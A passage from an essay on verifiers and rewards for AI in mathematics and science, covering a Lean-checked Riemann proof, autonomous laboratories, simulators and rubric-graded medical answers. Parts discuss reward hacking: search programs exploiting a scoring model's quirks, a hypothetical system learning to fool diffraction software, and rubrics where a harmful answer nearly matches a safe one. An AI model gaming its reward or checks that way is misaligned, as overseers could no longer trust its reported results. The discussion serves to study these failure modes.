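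Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was unclear what "several times over" could mean for them. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one group of symmetries to another. Studying primes up to X requires about √X lifts, or about 1,000 for primes up to a million.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* sets out how the rest fits together. The proof studies sums such as

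G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

The sum runs over whole numbers n up to y. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. The constant γ is about 0.577. At y = 10, the sum over prime powers is 9.11 and the expected value is 7.25, so G is 1.86. The theta lifts and other tools show that certain combinations of these sums stay below x^(½ + 9ε), for any small ε, throughout long stretches of numbers.

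A zero with real part 0.6 would make such a combination swing up and down by an amount that grows like x^0.6. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 16 million when x is a trillion, whereas √x is one million. The swing would eventually exceed the upper limit, so no such zero exists. The zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½, so if there are none to its right, there are none to its left.

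By Alpöge's account, he had planned since his student days to work on this problem, chose to combine two ideas that had appeared in a simpler setting, and steered the work toward a similar situation for the zeta function. Claude then supplied much of the technique, including in areas where Alpöge says he has little mastery. Maier notes that Alpöge's timeline runs from October 6 to November 16. Claude was far from working alone, but Alpöge couldn't give it worked solutions to imitate, since nobody had any.

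### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge published no paper. A prose version drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, using four criteria:

1. The statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
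2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two separate tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version, to rule out a changed definition somewhere in the files.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it, including con-leche.

The statement in the first criterion takes up a single line:

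```
∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. That line depends on a definition of the zeta function, which people had also written. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that formalized the function's theory and this statement. Without that project, the checkers could still have confirmed that Alpöge's code proved something, but experts would have needed longer to agree on what it proved.

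The original code was enormous mainly because Claude had to build so many tools. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only 6.6 percent of it made up the final argument, while much of the rest was established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Automatically deleting unused code could remove only about 8 percent. On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the new version proves the same statements and that all six kernels he ran accepted it.

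### Proofs that needed less steering

Expert guidance like Alpöge's isn't always necessary. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Quanta Magazine's comparison of Alpöge's months of work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted the same month. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can be set to meet a list of conditions, each on three variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but under the hypothesis the work must always multiply by some fixed factor, on average, with each added variable. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers found simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n)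 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives its own refutation and reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. People had still posed the question and spent decades establishing why it mattered.

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, also from October and checked by computer, depended more visibly on earlier work. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that a consistent mathematical version of it exists in four dimensions. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), written by a committee of five outside experts, accepts the proof but objects that it does not properly credit the human work it rests on. This objection also bears on the need for experts, because a model that trained without human proofs of this theorem could still have drawn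 heavily on what people had written about the theory.

These three results are all new and correct, so a model's ability to prove theorems is no longer limited to those humans have already proved. The results are weaker evidence about which kind of training made this possible. Accounts of the Riemann proof describe how Alpöge and Claude found it, but not how much of Claude's skill came from reinforcement learning and how much from mathematical text.

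### What the kernel cannot decide

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but it cannot check whether the statement expresses what somebody meant. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 2 − 3 is 0. This convention is sensible for a computer, which needs every expression to have a value, but it can change the meaning of ordinary algebra. The identity (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b² holds in ordinary algebra but fails in Lean when a and b are the natural numbers 2 and 3. The left side is 0² = 0, while the right side is 4 − 12 + 9, which is 9 because 4 − 12 is 0. The convention can also make a false statement true. The claim that n − 5 is at least 0 should be false when n is 2, but in Lean it is true for every natural number and easy to prove.

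Buzzard gives another example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The line `∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n` looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because a, b and c can all be 0. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this at once, but other statements are far harder to read. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI system wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully, and he regards the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right.

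Checking the Riemann proof was comparatively easy because people had already written and vetted the statement. In OpenAI's October collection, about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13 percent, had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, so this isn't strictly a translation error rate, but a reader who saw that a paper "came with Lean code" could easily assume the code covered the main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture of Lech from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4. Torres also describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. In such a case, the written argument can be wrong even if the formal theorem is sound.

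Translation errors matter much less in training than when someone relies on the result. AlphaProof could learn from a mistranslated problem, but a mathematician who relies on a mistranslated theorem may believe something false. A second AI system could compare the formal version with the original and would probably catch many mistakes, but it couldn't prove that the translation was correct.

The kernel also can't help choose what to prove. It would accept 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on forever. It can't judge the value of a definition either, because that depends on what mathematicians can do with it later. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that a badly run effort would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, describes one attempt to divide the work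 in a library called Tau Ceti, where AI systems write the mathematics and review one another's contributions while people decide the direction.

That division may not last, because a model could learn to predict which results mathematicians will find useful, as Tong and colleagues' models learned to predict citations. But the model would be learning from human choices, and no proof assistant could check whether those choices were good.

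A valid proof doesn't have to explain anything, either. Two days after the Riemann announcement, according to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the argument from beginning to end. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The version of the proof in the guide still leaves thirteen hypotheses unproved, though the Lean code proves the theorem in full. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results announced on the same day by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann result last.

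Mathematicians disagree about how much that matters. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, replied in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that a proof once required an author who understood it, but no longer does. He thinks Alpöge was right to publish so that everyone could start reading. Conrad's objection would have been stronger before proof assistants, when only a reader who understood a proof could check whether it was right. Now the objection is about the purpose of mathematics, which a kernel can't settle.

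### The human input that remains

Formal mathematics requires neither reference answers nor expert ratings of proofs, because the proof assistant's kernel checks each proof. R1-Zero depended more on human data, since DeepSeek still needed a known answer for each mathematics problem. Expert traces have also become much less important. AlphaProof needed only a modest number, and models have since proved theorems that no human had proved.

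Formal mathematics has not been shown to remove the dependence on human text. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said that Alpöge and Claude's argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The model did not have to reinvent that theory, and no experiment has yet shown that a model could do so from the axioms alone. Formal mathematics therefore supports the moderate position, which keeps the pretrained model, much better than it supports the plan of Silver's investors for a system with no human data. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the proof to move 37, AlphaGo's surprising move against Lee Sedol. He may not have intended it, but the comparison also applies to the use of human data, because that version of AlphaGo had started from human games.

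People still supply most of the important problems, including every famous conjecture that AI settled in 2026. They also designed the verifier, and most of that work is finished because a kernel needs to be written only once, although new fields keep needing new definitions. Experts are now needed most for the final check of what was proved. This may mean reading one line of Lean for a well-known conjecture, but it means reading thousands for the classification of finite simple groups. Someone still has to decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

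## Experiments and simulators as the check on scientific AI

A proof assistant can check a theorem entirely on a computer, but a system that designs alloys needs a measurement, or a calculation that stands in for one, to check whether an alloy will crack in a hot engine. Either can reward an idea that experts would have rated poorly, which is what Silver and Sutton want from a grounded reward. But these rewards usually come more slowly than those from a proof assistant. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics, where a program can generate and score huge numbers of candidates because checking each one takes very little computation, with biomedicine, where every test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

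### Decades of stored measurements

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, avoids the wait by learning from existing measurements. The version that won the field's prediction contest in 2020 trained on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. For most of these structures, researchers had crystallized the protein, fired X-rays at the crystals and worked out the positions of its atoms. The archive's American operators put the average cost of a structure at about $100,000, which would make AlphaFold's training set worth about $17 billion.

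During training, AlphaFold predicts where the atoms are, and the training program compares the prediction with the measured positions. AlphaFold doesn't imitate a biologist's reasoning, and no biologist rates its output. The measured structures are reference answers, but they are very expensive to produce. To get more out of them, DeepMind used an earlier version of AlphaFold, itself trained on the archive, to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other proteins, and then trained on its most confident predictions.

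Few fields have an archive like the one AlphaFold was trained on. Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT and then co-founded the materials company Periodic Labs, credits AlphaFold's success to decades of accumulated structures and says materials science badly lacks good data (机器之心, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了*, 2026). Two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions, papers omit important details, and hardly anyone publishes failures. If chemists try ten recipes and publish only the two that work, a model trained on their papers will predict that the recipes always work.

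Weather forecasting has more data to learn from. DeepMind trained its hurricane model on a reconstruction of past weather built from millions of observations, and on records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones over 45 years. When *Nature* published the results in August, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company compares this gain to about a decade of ordinary progress in forecasting.

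The 2026 season was a good test of DeepMind's hurricane model because nobody could have tuned it to storms that hadn't happened yet. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), through September 6 it predicted storms' paths more accurately than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its track forecasts also beat the US National Hurricane Center's official ones, by up to 30 percent at five days, and it was about level with the center on storm strength. The center's forecasters consult many models, including DeepMind's, so their track forecasts would have been more accurate if they had copied it. They may have had reasons not to, since the public would struggle to follow a forecast that swings with every new model run.

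Specialists still did much of the work behind these results. After a season, forecasters review satellite, ship and aircraft reports to determine each storm's position and strength. The model learned from such records, so it depended on forecasters' judgments of past storms, although it did not use their predictions. The reconstruction of past weather also depends on a conventional physics model to fill the gaps between observations. *Supplementary Information* to the *Nature* paper (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) lists several National Hurricane Center staff as authors.

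A weather archive grows every day because satellites and weather stations run whether or not anyone is training a model, while the protein archive grows only when someone pays to determine another structure. In either case, the learner can't choose the next measurement, so an archive is a poor verifier for designs that nobody has tried.

### Programs that a computer can score

For some designs, a computer can calculate how good they are. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, looks for better programs by writing them and running them. One of its tasks was to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, so that their radii added up to as much as possible. The search works as follows:

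1. A person writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program that places the circles, and an evaluator. The evaluator runs a program, checks that no circles overlap or stick out of the square, and adds up the radii.
2. A language model receives the description and some of the better programs found so far, and changes the code.
3. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
4. Good programs join the collection. The selection also favors variety, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.
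5. The process returns to step 2.

The radii in the best earlier arrangement added up to 2.634, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.635. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluator's scores determining which programs survive. The language model's weights stay fixed, so the scores guide a search instead of training the model.

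AlphaEvolve doesn't need an expert's solution, but experts do a lot of work to set up the problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the method to software that computes on encrypted data, describes a programmer supplying the evaluator, the starting code and expert-guided instructions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists in mathematics spent many months finding the unstated constraints and the rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In the circle problem, for example, an evaluator that didn't check the edges of the square would reward enormous circles. Specialists often discover these omissions only after seeing the result.

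A simulator lets a computer score actions in the physical world too. A tokamak is a fusion machine that uses a ring of magnetic coils to hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles hotter than the Sun's core. In *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained a neural network to control the 19 coils of a Swiss tokamak, adjusting their voltages 10,000 times a second. The machine can hold a plasma for up to three seconds and then needs about 15 minutes to cool, so a million attempts would take more than 28 years. The researchers therefore trained the network in a simulator, rewarding it for keeping the plasma in a requested shape and position. The network then controlled the real machine without further training.

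The network learned in a simulator built on physicists' knowledge, rather than by copying the controllers that engineers normally design for each plasma shape. The researchers wrote the targets and rewards. They also knew where the simulator was unreliable, and used penalties and early stops to keep the network away from those conditions.

### How a search exploits errors

The evaluator for the circles can be almost exact, but Sutton and Javed point out that a simulator of a plasma or a drug is an approximation. A system that searches hard for high scores tends to find designs that the simulator scores too highly.

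Suppose the real quality of a set of designs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds a random error of the same size. A program scores n designs and keeps the one with the highest score. On average:

- winner's score = √2 · m(n)
- winner's real quality = half its score

Here m(n) is the average of the largest of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For 1,000 designs, m is about 3.24, so the winner scores 4.58 but has a real quality of 2.29. For a million designs, m is about 4.86, so the winner scores 6.88 but has a real quality of 3.44. Searching a thousand times as many designs finds a better one, but the overestimate also grows, from 2.29 to 3.44. In practice the problem can be worse, because a simulator is often least accurate for the unfamiliar designs that a search for something new will explore.

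In *On Failure Modes in Molecule Generation and Optimization* (2019), Renz and colleagues measured this effect in drug design. They split published data on which molecules act on a given protein into two parts. A model trained on one part supplied the score, and a model trained on the other served as a control. They then had several programs search for molecules with a high score. Both models had learned from the same kind of data, but the scores rose well above the control model's ratings of the same molecules, because the programs had partly been learning the quirks of the scoring model.

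A second model can expose such errors only if it doesn't share them, so someone eventually has to make the molecule and test it. Even a company with its own laboratories needs more accurate simulators. In Latent Space's interview *The Lab of the Future Should Feel Like a Data Center*, two executives of Lila Sciences name the gap between physics simulations and reality as one of the bottlenecks they would most like to remove.

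### Laboratories run by a language model

Automated laboratories let a system test its own ideas. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the best-documented recent case in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments aimed at making cell-free protein synthesis cheaper, for a robotic laboratory owned by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. This method makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, the contents of broken-open bacteria, and additives chosen from dozens of options. The test protein glows green, so a machine can measure how much each mixture makes.

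GPT-5 designed 78 different mixtures for each plate of 384 tiny wells, with four copies of each mixture. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The reactions usually ran for 20 hours. GPT-5 then received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. Over six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. The cost of a gram of protein fell from $698, the best published figure, to $422, and the amount of protein per liter rose by 27 percent.

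Smith and colleagues write that people mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials, but they also report that Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots. The staff reformulated some of the chemical stocks when early results varied too much between copies of the same mixture, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. Before the fourth round, they introduced a new DNA design and a better way of preparing the bacterial extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that held the record. Performance then jumped, but it is not known how much each change contributed.

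According to the published figures, the record mixture cost $1,676 a liter and the new one about $1,283. Extract and DNA account for roughly $328 of that $393 difference. The standard protocol set extract at 25 percent of every reaction, compared with 30 percent in the record mixture, and used a little over half as much DNA. People therefore seem to have chosen the amounts that produced most of the saving per liter. GPT-5 did useful work in finding additives that would produce more protein from less extract, but it did not cut the cost by 40 percent on its own.

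Even a real measurement can be a proxy for a different one. The $422 figure comes from small tubes filled by hand, where the reactions get more oxygen than in the 384-well plates. The winning mixture made 3.04 grams per liter in the tubes but 0.29 in the plates, where another mixture made 0.72. The winning mixture may also suit the green protein better than others. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the top mixtures on 12 other proteins, six reached levels that a standard laboratory test could detect.

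The experiments also tested, on a small scale, how well designs can be judged in advance. In the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as the head of a laboratory, criticized and scored the designs. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs kept falling after the researchers dropped the scoring. This isn't conclusive, but it supports Silver and Sutton's preference for results over predictions.

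Two executed plates had serious design faults. On one, a unit-conversion error left only two sugars in every well, and no protein formed. The error wasted a plate and most of a day, whereas a mistake like that in a game wastes a fraction of a second.

In chemistry, the model has also helped choose the problem. OpenAI connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry system, which has its own robotic laboratory. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* says the two systems picked the research area, wrote and rated the proposals, and ran the experiments. They worked on a reaction that joins two pieces of a potential drug and often gives poor yields. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that an unexpected additive raised yields for over 80 percent of the starting materials tested. The mean yield rose from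 16.6 to 25.2 percent in two rounds of experiments, according to AI Brief's *OpenAI says GPT-5.4 helped improve a medicinal chemistry reaction* (2026). R&D World reports that chemists then repeated representative reactions by hand to confirm the results. Working with Google's Gemini 4, Maria later conceived and validated a new reaction in 31 days.

Lila Sciences wants experiments to train the model as well as guide it. *LILA’s ADVANCED AI* calls the company's laboratories the world's largest verifier for science and says their results supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Lila's *From prompt to CAR-T* (2026) reports that its system has designed, made and tested more than 950,000 sequences of mRNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. One use is a cancer therapy in which mRNA reprograms a patient's immune cells inside the body. After six months of work at a tenth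 of the usual cost, Lila had a version that removed more of the target cells in monkeys than the benchmark did. Mentat's *Thirteen designs versus a few hundred thousand* estimates that this work covered 200,000 to 300,000 variants for a few million dollars, or about $10 each.

Lila also has an example of Silver and Sutton's concern about expert ratings, from its search for catalysts without platinum-group metals. *The Lab of the Future* recounts that the model's suggestions were boring at first, then ones that an expert with 40 papers called stupid, and finally the best performers the company had made. This is one anecdote, and Lila presumably has others in which the expert was right. People also still do the parts of the work that aren't worth automating.

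University laboratories report similar loops on a smaller scale. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that picks questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. It combines language models and automated reasoning with Eve, a robot originally built for drug discovery. Google's Co-Scientist produced single-layer semiconductors at the first attempt with growth recipes it had designed. *Google's AI runs real lab experiments that hold up* (Linford, 2026) reports that it worked alongside human experts in the laboratory but fully autonomously in computer science, where it could run its own tests. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, concludes that such laboratories show that AI can close the experimental loop within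 a limited setup, but not that it can work unattended as a general scientist.

### The A-Lab dispute

The green protein was easy to measure because more light meant more protein. Identifying a newly made solid is harder. In November 2023, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues presented the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. The A-Lab mixed powders, baked them, examined the products with X-rays and used the results to choose its next recipe. According to Chemistry World, it made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days, running 21 experiments a day.

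The A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction. Layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles, given by

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. At the usual wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter), a strong reflection at 15 degrees means the layers are 2.98 ångströms apart. A powder produces a pattern of such reflections, which chemists compare with known patterns. ICDD maintains a reference collection for this purpose, and its 2026 edition lists more than 1.1 million data sets.

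A new compound isn't in any collection, so the A-Lab's software compared its patterns with ones calculated from predicted structures. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) objected to this step in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They reviewed all the reported products and concluded that none was a new material. They considered the automatic fitting of the patterns unreliable, and they found that the predictions ignored disorder. A prediction might give two metals separate positions in the crystal, when in the real powder they share the same positions at random. The two versions can have very similar patterns, and the disordered one was often a known material.

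Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, defended the results but conceded that a human could fit the patterns better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. About two years after publication, *Nature* issued a correction. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalyzed the other 40 patterns by hand. They confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 and found four inconclusive. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

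The software had therefore interpreted most of the patterns acceptably, at least according to its makers' reanalysis, but the claim to have discovered new materials did not hold up. A diffraction pattern can help to identify what a sample contains, but establishing whether the material is new requires a literature search by someone who can recognize a disordered version of a known compound. The four doubtful cases matter more for training. If a system earned a reward each time its software identified the target, it could learn to make powders that the software misidentifies, much as Renz and colleagues' programs learned the quirks of a scoring model.

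Better software may take over more of the reading. Periodic Labs, which Fedus co-founded with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, an author of the A-Lab paper, found that even a small laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could interpret. In September 2026, it released Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters that it trained on its own laboratory's data to interpret diffraction patterns. 机器之心 reports that Neon does better than GPT-6 Astra on the company's benchmark. The company also records the purpose of each experiment, because old measurements are almost useless if nobody knows what they were meant to test. It tried having scientists wear cameras, but they disliked them, so it settled on spoken notes and uploaded notebooks, which are a kind of expert trace.

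In *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, Sisson (2026) writes that the A-Lab now works at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely. People also decide what to test next, and they still have to verify and interpret the results.

### The price of a reward

The table shows what it takes to get one new result from each source, with a game of Go for comparison. The last two rows are live experiments.

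| Source of the reward | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Go game in AlphaZero's self-play | About 170 games finished per second, on 5,000 chips | Under 1 cent, if a chip costs $1 an hour |
| New protein structure for an archive | Often months or years | About $100,000, but almost nothing to reuse |
| Program scored by AlphaEvolve | Seconds to hours | Computing time |
| Protein mixture at Ginkgo | Usually 20 hours; about 200 mixtures a day | About 10 cents in ingredients for four copies, without plates, machines or staff |
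| mRNA variant at Lila | 200,000 to 300,000 in under six months | Roughly $10 |

AlphaZero could have played 36,000 games of Go in about three and a half minutes. Laboratory experiments are much slower. Running more of them at once narrows the gap but doesn't shorten the wait before the next round. Ginkgo's last three rounds took two months, or about three weeks each. Some of the waiting is due to equipment, which can be improved. Lila, for example, rebuilt one measurement of how materials absorb gas so that it runs about 2,500 times faster. Other waits are set by nature. Lila's chief technology officer said, in effect, that nobody can speed up the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery.

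A model that already knows chemistry can learn from far fewer results than AlphaZero needed. GPT-5 designed its first mixtures without any examples, and it suggested several ingredients of the record recipe before it had seen the paper. It got that knowledge from human text. At present prices, live experiments look affordable for improving a pretrained model in one field, but much too slow for a system that must discover chemistry from nothing. Even R1-Zero, which started from a pretrained model, made about 150 times as many attempts as the number of mixtures Ginkgo tested.

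On December 1, 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a program that pairs its researchers with Lila's laboratories, Newsroom America reports. No result so far distinguishes between what the model learned from experiments, what it already knew, and what the staff improved. A useful trial would give the same number of experiments to each of two copies of one model, an ordinary optimization program, and a team of specialists. One copy would train on its real results, while the other would receive results shuffled among its experiments, so that it could learn nothing from them. The staff would fix the materials and procedures in advance and log all their hours, and an outside laboratory would interpret the final measurements without knowing which of the four had produced each design.

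The trial should then move to a new problem, and later to another. If the copy trained on real results needed fewer experiments and staff hours each time, while the other copy didn't improve, it would be learning how to do science from the experiments. If it had to start over with each new problem, laboratories would still be optimizing one recipe at a time and would need specialists to set up every campaign.

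## Whether expert judgment can be written down as a reward

An instrument can measure how much protein a mixture makes, but not whether a doctor's advice suits the patient. For tasks like giving medical advice, developers increasingly use a rubric, a list of written criteria, usually weighted. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Polanyi gave a reason to expect such lists to be incomplete, and several experiments now show what happens when a model is trained to satisfy one.

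### From a reference answer to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the version of the method that later studies treat as standard. The team collected about 20,000 medical questions and about 20,000 science questions, all with reference answers. For each question, a language model read the reference answer, wrote a list of criteria (7.5 on average), and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The team used the reference answers in place of experts, who would have been too expensive to hire for 40,000 questions.

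The reward for an answer y to a question x is

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. With a single criterion that a program can check, such as "the final answer is 77", the formula reduces to an ordinary verifiable reward.

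One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (a unit for amounts of dissolved salts). The reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. The table shows how two invented answers do on four of the rubric's seven criteria. Answer A calculates the 780, notes that the acidosis is severe, and recommends giving the full amount within four hours. Answer B recommends 150 and explains why, but skips the formula.

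| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 in the first four hours | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Notes that the base deficit shows severe acidosis | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 1.3 / 3.0 = 0.43 | 1.7 / 3.0 = 0.57 |

The safer answer scores only slightly higher. Without the explanation, it would have scored 1.0 / 3.0, or 0.33, which is lower than the score of an answer that could harm the patient.

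During training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each question 16 times, GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, and the model was updated on the resulting rewards with GRPO, the algorithm also used for R1-Zero. Gunjal and colleagues also tried asking the judge for one score from 1 to 10 based on the whole rubric, so people didn't have to choose numerical weights. This version did best overall.

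### How much the experts added

The best rubric-trained version scored up to 31 percent higher in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical test, and 7 percent higher on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, than a model trained on a judge's overall score without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on HealthBench, so the model may partly have learned what that judge accepts. GPQA largely avoids this problem because it is multiple choice, and the gain there was much smaller.

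Gunjal and colleagues also compared sources of criteria. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had written criteria, and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score, percent |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9 |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
| Rubrics a model wrote alone | 32.0 |
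| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8 |
| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9 |

The expert's answer was far more useful as a source of criteria than as an example to copy. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model derived from reference answers, so an expert might only need to answer the question. Even that may become unnecessary as models improve. In a related run, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2 percent, compared with 32.4 percent for rubrics by the smaller o3-mini. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might close the remaining gap with rubrics based on reference answers.

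Other comparisons are mixed. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) found that human-written rubrics beat model-written ones on seven of nine measures. On science questions from experts, the scores were 39.2 percent with human-written rubrics and 37.1 percent with model-written ones. *Writer-R1* (2026) reports the opposite result in creative writing, where a model revising its drafts scored 0.864 with criteria from a small rubric-writing model and 0.838 with criteria curated by people. So far, experts seem to write better criteria than models in technical fields, but only by a few points.

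### How often physicians agree

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and GPT-4.1 grades responses against the criteria. To test GPT-4.1's grading, OpenAI had physicians grade responses on 34 criteria that many conversations share.

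*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed the resulting 60,896 verdicts and found that physicians who graded the same response on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Simple agreement is a poor measure of a judge here, because physicians marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, and a judge that always said "met" would agree with them just as often. OpenAI therefore used macro-F1, which averages two scores from 0 to 1, one for recognizing met criteria and one for recognizing unmet criteria. A judge that always said "met" would score about 0.87 and 0, for an average of 0.44.

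As a judge, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 from an independent repeat on a sample of the data. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which uses a Japanese version of the test, reports a result less favorable to model judges. On 52 of the original English cases, they scored about 0.67 against physicians, who scored 0.73 against one another.

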